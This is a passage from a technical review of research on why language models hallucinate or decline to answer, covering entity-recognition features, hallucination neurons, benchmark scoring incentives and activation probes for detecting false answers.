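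In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had each model complete prompts about their attributes. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels contain some errors, since a model can guess an attribute of a player it has no information about, or have learned facts that the prompts did not cover.

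The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the last token of each name into features. For each feature they calculated a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature active on 80 per cent of known names and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.75. For features that respond to unknown names, the score was the unknown rate minus the known rate. Each feature's rank depended on its lowest score across the four types, so a feature that worked only for basketball players could not come first.

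In Gemma 2 2B, the scores of the best features rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked for all four types were also in the middle layers. The top "known" feature is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the top "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often. These results don't show whether the features track how often the model has seen a name or whether it can recall facts about it, because the two usually go together.

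The features came from the base model, which was not trained to decline. To test whether the chat model uses them, the researchers steered it while it answered questions about unknown names. Adding the direction for unknown names at the end of the name and in the tokens after the question raised the refusal rate of Gemma 2 2B to nearly 100 per cent for all four types. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the direction for known names reduced refusals slightly, and in one case the model invented an answer about a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

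The steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream it was added to, so the rate of nearly 100 per cent shows what extreme steering can do. Another experiment is better evidence of what happens normally. The researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write to the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. They conclude that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

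The same features affect attribute extraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the heads that copy attributes to the end of the prompt attend more strongly to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the "known" direction increased it.

However, weak attention to a name does not always lead a model to decline. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that when fine-tuning data contained a larger share of unknown facts, models attended less to the key names in a question and hallucinated more. Hallucinations fell substantially when the researchers controlled attention during training. In both studies, less attention means that less information about the subject reaches the answer position, so something else must determine whether the model guesses or declines.

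Familiarity is also a weak predictor of errors on questions that a model does answer. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features whose activation just before the answer began differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature responds to missing information of any kind, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The test excluded basketball players because the model declined almost every question about them.

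### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced which features led Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin its reply about Batkin with an apology. One group of features responds to the word "sport" and raises the scores of names of sports. A competing group, which they label "can't answer", raises the score of an apology. In other text, the "can't answer" features are active where the assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

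The "can't answer" features receive their main input from features that are active on almost any prompt in the chat format, so they are on by default, even without any sign that a question is difficult. Features for unfamiliar names, which also seem to turn on whenever a name appears, strengthen them further.

The model has features specific to Michael Jordan. They activate more general features for known people and known answers, which inhibit both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features. With the apology suppressed, the sports features determine the first word, and the model answers "Basketball". The model has no such features for Batkin, so it declines by default.

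Several of this account's predictions held. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

Contrary to another prediction, activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the question about Jordan did not make the model decline, although steering with a similar feature had worked in Gemma. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have identified only part of the mechanism. They may be missing the role of attention, because their method copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. If recognising a name also makes later heads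 attend to it more, as in Gemma, the method would miss that effect.

A model can also decline for reasons unrelated to what it can recall. In an example from Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, asking Claude to answer as a preschool student strengthened features for "I don't know", even though Claude could otherwise answer the question.

### A familiar name without the answer

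When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer.

The circuit's activity was consistent with this difference. For Batson, none of the "known answer" features were active. For Karpathy, several were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batson, the "can't answer" features became less active and the model invented a paper.

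Familiarity with a name is usually a good guide to whether a model can answer, since a model that has often seen a name has probably also learned the facts people ask about. It fails when someone asks for an obscure fact about a well-known subject. The model's usual recall process then produces a plausible answer. The model associates Karpathy with deep learning, and deep learning with that paper.

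Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes such errors as cases in which Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The Karpathy example is less extreme, because the model had correct information about his field. It lacked an answer to this particular question, and the features that permitted a reply did not reflect that.

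The evidence comes from a single false citation. The suppression experiment shows that these features help permit the reply, but the test with Jordan showed that suppressing them also pushes the model toward declining when its answer is correct. To find out how many false answers arise this way, researchers would have to measure the features across many questions about well-known people, including questions the model answers correctly.

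### Pressure to answer in open models

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the same choice in ten open chat models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Their questions either had no definite answer or came with text from which the necessary information was missing, and they mixed these with answerable ones. Just before the first word of the response, they calculated

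Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins a refusal)

A positive Δ predicts that the model will answer. For one unanswerable question, Δ was 3.25 in Qwen 3.5 4B, so the leading answer token was about 26 times as probable as the leading refusal token. The sign of Δ matched what the models did next in 97.6 per cent of cases.

Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it separated the two with an average AUROC of 0.811. But it was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The models therefore had some information about which questions they could not answer, but often answered anyway.

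To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to every attention head and MLP layer that could scale its output down to zero. They trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then added pressure to either open or close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure formed the circuit, typically about 5 per cent of the total. Those that favoured answering were mostly in earlier layers than those that favoured declining. Even when a model eventually declined, its components' contributions favoured answering until about four-fifths of the way through the model. The later push toward declining was often too weak to prevent an answer.

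Removing the components labelled as favouring answering made the models answer more often, so the labels for the two groups are less clear than they seem. After the removal, 31.7 per cent of decisions switched from declining to answering, and only 3.4 per cent switched the other way. This is probably because the gates select components by how differently they act on answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that lowers Δ on unanswerable questions and doesn't change it on answerable ones would be placed in this group, and removing it would lead to more answers.

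Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and recognition overrides this, whereas in these models the push to answer builds up first. The models, their training and the questions all differ. A question about an unknown future or a missing document can contain only familiar names, so features for familiar names would not lead the model to decline. The push to answer could also build up first in a model that declines by default, since a signal present from the start can affect the output in the late layers.

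Strengthening the late components is a poor remedy. Amplifying them by up to three times made the models answer about a third fewer unanswerable questions, but raised the share of answerable questions they wrongly declined from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. A small network trained on the separate contributions of the circuit's components did better on both counts. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than those based on the sign of Δ, and it wrongly declined only 12.7 per cent of answerable questions. Much of the useful information is therefore present in the components but lost when the model adds their outputs together.

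### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) looked for single MLP neurons that reflect a model's tendency to give false answers. They asked chat models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining. For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it added at the answer's tokens by the length of the layer's whole output.

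They then trained a linear classifier to recognise false answers from these measurements. Its training penalised the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights, fewer than one in a thousand, are the H-Neurons. The table gives the accuracy of such classifiers, in per cent, on new trivia questions and on questions about invented things, compared with classifiers that use the same number of random neurons:

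| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

The classifier was trained only on true and false answers, so it learned to tell those apart but not to distinguish answering from declining. The connection with declining comes from a second experiment, in which Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt misleading claims from the prompt, give up a correct answer when the user doubted it, and follow harmful instructions. They call this over-compliance and regard a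 false answer as one form of it, since the model gives the user a reply even though the reply is untrue.

The trend had exceptions. As the factor increased, Gemma 3 4B, for example, agreed with mistaken users more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model into unusual states, which could also account for some of the changes they attribute to over-compliance.

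They also argue that these neurons originate in pre-training, the main training on large amounts of text. Classifiers trained on the chat models still detected false answers in the corresponding base models, and fine-tuning had changed the weights of these neurons less than those of most others. This is good evidence that a signal of false answers exists before fine-tuning. The experiments on compliance used the chat models, so they don't show that the neurons already promoted compliance before fine-tuning.

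Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. The detection result replicated. In Gemma, classifiers using two to nine neurons reached an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 on questions from web searches.

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy only slightly, from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent for Gemma on trivia and from 48.6 to 47.7 per cent for MedGemma on biomedical questions. Both changes were statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons as a group affect the models' answers. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered Gemma's accuracy to 48.2 per cent, so more than half of its drop may have little to do with the selected neurons.

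The drop in accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the original account, because switching off neurons that cause false answers should not make a model less accurate. One explanation is that the scoring counted every refusal as wrong, so a model that guessed less would lose the points it had gained from lucky guesses. The replication did not report refusals separately or repeat the tests of over-compliance.

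Cavus and colleagues reject the stronger claim that the tendency resides in these specific neurons. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the selection. The classifier chooses arbitrarily among such neurons because it penalises the sum of absolute weights. Suppose that two neurons always have the same activation and that the classifier needs to give them a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 whether the classifier puts all the weight on one neuron or splits it equally, so small variations in the data determine which neuron is selected. A penalty on squared weights would favour the equal split, for which it is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 instead of 1. When the researchers switched to squared weights, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. Resampling the training data also changed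 the selection considerably, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions.

How far the signal generalises depends on the task. In Cavus and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on trivia reached 0.868 on biomedical questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models on six kinds of task and found an average AUROC of 0.783 within a task but only 0.563 across tasks. Their tasks included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding security flaws in code, where a model can be wrong without missing a fact. The neurons may therefore share a signal for failed recall, but they are unlikely to detect errors in general.

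### Why training may favour a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute false answers to what training rewards. They do not examine a model's internal workings. The first part of their argument covers pre-training, and the second covers the tests that developers use afterwards.

The first part shows that a model can make errors even if its training text contains none. Consider the task of sorting statements into valid and false ones, with equal numbers of each. A language model can serve as a sorter if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

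error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies at that threshold. Pre-training tends to make δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model misclassifies 10 per cent of such statements and δ is 0.01, its error rate must be at least 18.7 per cent.

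Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has not seen. Statisticians commonly use the number of facts that appear only once in a sample to estimate how many are missing from it. On this basis, one theory predicts that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model will hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape this limit, though it would be a bad model of the training text. Later training could therefore remove many of these errors by teaching a model to decline. The second part of the argument is that most tests discourage declining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns none. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues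 examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, so a model that is 40 per cent sure would expect to lose 0.2 points by answering. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points.

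This suggests why weak recognition might be enough to override a refusal, as in the Karpathy example. If tests reward lucky guesses, training for higher scores should push a model to answer even on slight evidence that it knows the answer. Training could do this by weakening the "can't answer" features or by making them easier to inhibit. Neither study tested this link, and a public benchmark's scoring rule does not show what a developer rewarded in training. Some developers clearly reward declining, since Claude 3.5 Haiku does it by default and Google added examples of refusals to Gemma 2's training to reduce hallucinations. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that further fine-tuning can erode a model's ability to decline.

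Better scoring would also leave part of the problem unsolved. To follow a confidence threshold, a model has to estimate whether it can answer the specific question, and a feature that responds to familiar names gives the same signal whether someone asks for Karpathy's field or for one of his papers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

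## Detecting false answers from internal activations

When a model gives a false answer instead of declining, someone can catch the error by looking up every claim, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper option is a detector that reads the activations the model already produces. Most of these detectors are linear probes, and how well they work depends on how researchers label the training answers and where in the text they read the activations.

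### Training a probe

The training data come from the model's own answers. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, put questions with known answers to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights and let them reply freely. They compared each reply with the known answer, labelled it correct or wrong, and left out refusals. For each reply, the researcher saves the vector h at one token and one layer, and fits

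p = σ(w · h + b)

where w has one weight for each entry of h, b is a fixed offset, σ is the logistic function and p is the estimated probability that the answer is false. If y is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a correct one, training adjusts w and b to make the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

as small as possible. For example, if w · h + b is 1.5, then p is 0.82. This adds 0.20 to the total if the answer is false but 1.70 if it is correct, so confident mistakes cost the most. The language model's own weights stay fixed.

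A vector in a model of this size has about 4,000 entries, so a probe trained on a few thousand answers can easily fit chance patterns in the data. The usual remedy is a penalty on large weights. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports that a stronger penalty alone raised the average AUROC of its probes from 0.935 to 0.957.

Researchers choose the layer by training a probe on each one and keeping the probe that does best on a separate validation set. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) split the TriviaQA questions into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 17,944 for testing. The best of Qwen3 8B's 36 layers was typically layer 25. In the 64-layer version of Qwen3, it was layer 53 or 57, depending on whether the probe read the activations before or after the answer.

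*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler method. As in steering, it took the difference between two average activations, and w was the difference between the average for questions the model answered correctly and the average for those it got wrong. This worked well with only 160 questions, and performance was the same with 2,560 questions as with 48,540.

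The developer then sets a threshold, and the system flags any answer whose p is above it. A lower threshold catches more false answers but also flags more correct ones. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that any single threshold works well enough to use.

### Where to read the activations

A probe can predict how well a model will answer questions about a subject before the model has seen any of them. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) gave models the words "This document describes" followed by the subject's name. They took the vectors at the name's last token from three layers about three quarters of the way through the model, where enrichment should be well advanced, and averaged them. From this average, the probe predicted the share of questions about the subject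 that the model would answer correctly.

The study used 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each. In six models, the correlation between the accuracy the probe predicted and the model's actual accuracy was between 0.58 and 0.68. Views of the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe had detected more than how well known a subject was. A similar probe predicted how accurate a biography written by the model would be. A system could use such a score to determine when to look up documents before answering. But the score, like the features for familiar names, is the same for every question about a subject.

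The activations at the end of a question can reflect both its subject and what the user wants to know. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied a probe to these activations, before the model wrote anything. They compared the probe with classifiers that were given only a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, one of these classifiers did slightly better than the probe, so a detector can do well on familiar data just by learning which questions are hard. On questions about people's birth years, however, the probe's AUROC was 0.10 to 0.22 higher than that of the best alternative, which is better evidence that the activations contain information about the model's own ability.

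A probe that reads activations at the end of the question cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one if the model gives both to the same question, because the activations at that point are identical each time. To tell the answers apart, the probe has to read activations from the answer itself.

Orgad and colleagues found that the best place is the exact answer, the tokens whose replacement would change whether the reply is correct. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". The table gives the AUROC of probes at different positions, and of a score that uses only the model's output:

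| Reading position | Mistral 7B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token score in the exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Probing at the exact answer gives a large advantage in most columns but only 0.02 for Llama on trivia. It also required the researchers to use a language model to find the exact answer in each reply. The signal was strong just after the question, weakened as the model wrote introductory words, and peaked at the answer. This suggests that a probe first picks up the difficulty of the question and later the quality of the answer.

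### Disagreement among sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed this method for confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They sample ten answers and group those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges. If P(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

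H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Suppose a model is asked ten times which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it answers pickleball four times, tennis three times, chess twice and golf once. The semantic entropy of these answers is 1.28. If ten answers about Michael Jordan all mean basketball, their semantic entropy is zero, even if their wording differs. Ordinary entropy over word sequences would count "Basketball" and "He played basketball" as different answers.

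Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. Asking the model to judge its own answer gave 0.698, and a trained probe gave 0.687. The probe used only the final hidden state, which later work suggests is a poor choice.

The grouping step can fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method counted two meanings and wrongly predicted a confabulation. More fundamentally, semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training text.

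Measuring semantic entropy also takes five to ten times as much computation as generating one answer, because it requires sampling several. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a statistical estimate that needs 41 per cent fewer samples on average for the same performance. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed nearly all of the extra computation by training a linear probe to predict from a single answer whether semantic entropy would be high or low. They still sample ten answers to each training question, but do not need to know which answers are correct.

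These probes predicted high semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when given activations from before the answer. As a check, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to its trivia questions. Accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of semantic entropy also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

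The probes detected false answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the test questions resembled the training questions. On new tasks, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the correctness probes. They were still less accurate than sampling, and because they predict disagreement among the model's answers, they are unlikely to detect an error the model makes consistently.

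### How simple the signal is

Lee and colleagues argue that false answers differ from correct ones mainly by a shift in the average activation, so the more complex detectors many researchers have tried, such as networks that combine activations from several layers, are mostly unnecessary. They ran their models on ready-made factual and hallucinated answers from three datasets. They then subtracted the average activation vector for the factual answers from the average for the hallucinated ones, and scored each answer only by its position along the resulting direction.

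That direction gave an average AUROC of 0.834 in three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. When the researchers removed it from the activations and trained a logistic regression on what was left, the AUROC was 0.499. The second number is weaker evidence than it seems, because logistic regression would do no better than guessing on any dataset treated this way. The direction is the difference between the two groups' averages, so removing it makes those averages equal, and logistic regression then fits its training data best by giving every entry a weight of zero.

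A logistic regression on the full vectors reached 0.952, so the other directions help. They can help even if the averages differ in only one direction. For example, suppose one entry of the vector contains the signal plus noise, and another contains only the same noise. The second entry has the same average for factual and hallucinated answers, but subtracting it from the first leaves only the signal. Lee and colleagues tested a classifier that corrects for such correlations and assumes nothing else about the data. It reached 0.920, 73 per cent of the way from 0.834 to 0.952.

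More complex probes did no better than simple ones, which is the best evidence that simple probes suffice. A small neural network trained on the same vectors scored within 0.002 of logistic regression in every test, and none of 12 alternative designs beat logistic regression.

All of this applies to answers that the model reads. In a small test with Qwen2.5 7B, Lee and colleagues took the direction they had found using ready-made answers and applied it to answers the model had written itself. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, and the direction found using the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the first. Probes can still work on a model's own answers, as Orgad and colleagues found, but they have to be trained on such answers.

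Simple probes leave room for improvement on trivia questions. Mrykhin and Malykh's linear probes had an AUROC of about 0.76 on answers from Qwen3 models, at all three model sizes. They then added a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which work like an instruction written in numbers instead of words, and trained them together with the probe. This raised the AUROC to 0.856 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.868 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The final classifier was still linear, so the improvement came from changing what the model computed.

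The form of the classifier can also matter when a model reasons at length before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B from before it began to write. At high reasoning effort, a linear probe predicted whether the model would succeed with an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76.

### Names, dates and citations in long answers

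A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so one score for the whole answer is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model generates it. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has a clear beginning and end, while a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

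The researchers collected more than 20,000 prompts on topics such as medicine, law and science, including requests for biographies and for references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence, and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. To count as supported, an entity had to be real and correct in its context. The researchers treated the other two labels as hallucinated.

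These labels contain many errors. A human checker agreed with 84 per cent of a sample of 50. In a larger test, the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6 per cent of them, but also marked 15.8 per cent of the unchanged entities as hallucinated.

Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes read a layer 95 per cent of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, and later in training the researchers computed the loss on this maximum. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last digits may be wrong, so the probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score.

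They also trained probes with low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to the model's weights, so that training could change the activations as well as the probe. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Perplexity is higher when the probability the model gave a token is lower, and token entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are across possible tokens at that point.

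| Method | Long answers | Medical prompts | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Asking the model whether a sentence it had written contained a hallucination worked fairly well for trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

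The table's comparison with semantic entropy is less decisive for long answers than it appears. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity, sampled ten continuations and measured how much they disagreed. But continuations can differ even when the model is sure of the facts, because a biography could go on to mention either the person's family or their profession. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem by turning each claim into questions and sampling answers. Their method is much slower, and the table does not include it.

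The trivia scores are high partly because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five tries or wrong in all five. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on these questions (0.94 against 0.92).

The probes did as well on the medical prompts, which were not in their training data, as on the general ones. But the general prompts also covered medicine, so this tests the probes on new questions more than on a new field. Mathematics is further from the training data. Each mathematics solution was scored by its highest-scoring token and labeled by whether its final answer was right. Longer solutions have more tokens that could score high, and hard problems often need longer solutions, so length may explain part of the result.

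Probes trained only on long answers did almost as well on trivia as probes trained on trivia. On long answers, however, probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, so the expensive labels for long answers seem to be necessary. Probes with adapters also worked on text that other models had written, where their AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

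The adapters can make the model worse at handling general requests. Without any restriction, the adapted Llama 3.1 8B won 35.9 per cent of comparisons with the original model, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality. Penalising changes to the model's output probabilities raised this to 52.8 per cent and lowered the AUROC on long answers only from 0.894 to 0.890. The plain linear probe, which does not affect the model, scored 0.854.

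Probes for entities can miss false claims about how real things are related. For example, a sentence saying that someone was elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 may be false, even though the academy and the year are both real. In such cases, the labelling system sometimes marked the whole phrase. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes a later system that uses one probe to find where each entity begins and ends, and another to detect whether the entity is hallucinated.

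### False alarms when errors are rare

How far a user can trust a flag depends on how common errors are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose an answer, or a set of answers, contains 1,000 entities, of which 50 are false. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the false ones and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the correct ones gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entities | 45 | 5 | 50 |
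| Correct entities | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags (32 per cent) are right. If 500 of the entities were false, the same detector would raise 500 flags and 450 of them would be right. For nine in ten flags to be right when only 50 entities are false, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 5 of the 950 correct ones.

Current probes are less accurate than the detector in this example. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated entities in long answers, at a threshold where it also flagged 10 per cent of the correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 entities were false, it would flag about 131, and 36 of those would be false.

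The same problem affects the training labels. If the labelling system made errors at the rates measured on the Wikipedia passages, it would mark about 190 of these 1,000 entities as hallucinated, but only 40 of those 190 would be false. The actual labels are more reliable than this because the researchers chose prompts that produce many hallucinations, but as a result the training text contains more errors than many ordinary answers.

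Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be misleading when most of the steps being checked are not hallucinated. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports more than 87 per cent accuracy at detecting hallucinated steps while a model reasons. About a fifth of the 200,000 steps in the study were hallucinated. On a test set with the same mix, a detector that never flagged anything would be about 80 per cent accurate.

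Flags are more useful on questions that a model usually gets wrong. Obeso and colleagues used their probes to make Llama 3.3 70B stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the share of questions it answered fell from 76.1 to 19.1 per cent, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 27.9 to 50.4 per cent. For every 100 questions, the probe blocked about 45 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so about four in five of the blocked answers were wrong. But the 12 right answers it blocked were more than half of the 21 that the model had given without the probe.

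## What the detection signal measures and whether it can correct answers

A probe that separates false answers from correct ones has not necessarily found a signal of truth. In training it receives only activations and labels, and it will use anything in the activations that goes with the labels. There are at least four candidates, and each predicts something different:

| The probe responds to | What we would then expect |
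|---|---|
| Whether the answer is true | It works on every kind of error and on new datasets |
| The model's confidence | The probabilities of the output tokens work as well as the probe |
| Familiarity with the subject | It misses errors about well-known subjects |
| Features of the test set | A classifier that never receives the activations works as well |

Several of these could contribute to the same AUROC, so the practical question is how much each one explains.

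### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this an associated hallucination, a false answer that depends strongly on what the model has learned about the subject. If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston but says she was born in Portland, the answer is an unassociated hallucination. The model produces the Obama error by the same process as a correct answer, so a probe that detects whether recall took place should miss it.

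To test this, Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. They sorted the false answers by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking, and M is their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

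JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

For example, if blocking changes the probabilities of the only two candidates from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is 0.19. If blocking changes nothing, the divergence is zero. An error counted as associated if its divergence was above the average for correct answers. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16 per cent of its errors were associated.

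The researchers then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. For each test they trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 false answers. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA:

| Signal | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Vector at the end of the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |
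| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with no score above 0.63 for associated errors. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers did not solve the problem either. In LLaMA, this method scored 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

Part of this result follows from the labelling method. Unassociated errors are defined as those that change little when the model cannot attend to the subject, so a detector based on attention to the subject should find them. Cheang and colleagues also corrupted the subject's vectors directly, which affected associated errors about as much as correct answers. This removes much the same information as blocking attention to the subject, although they consider it an independent check.

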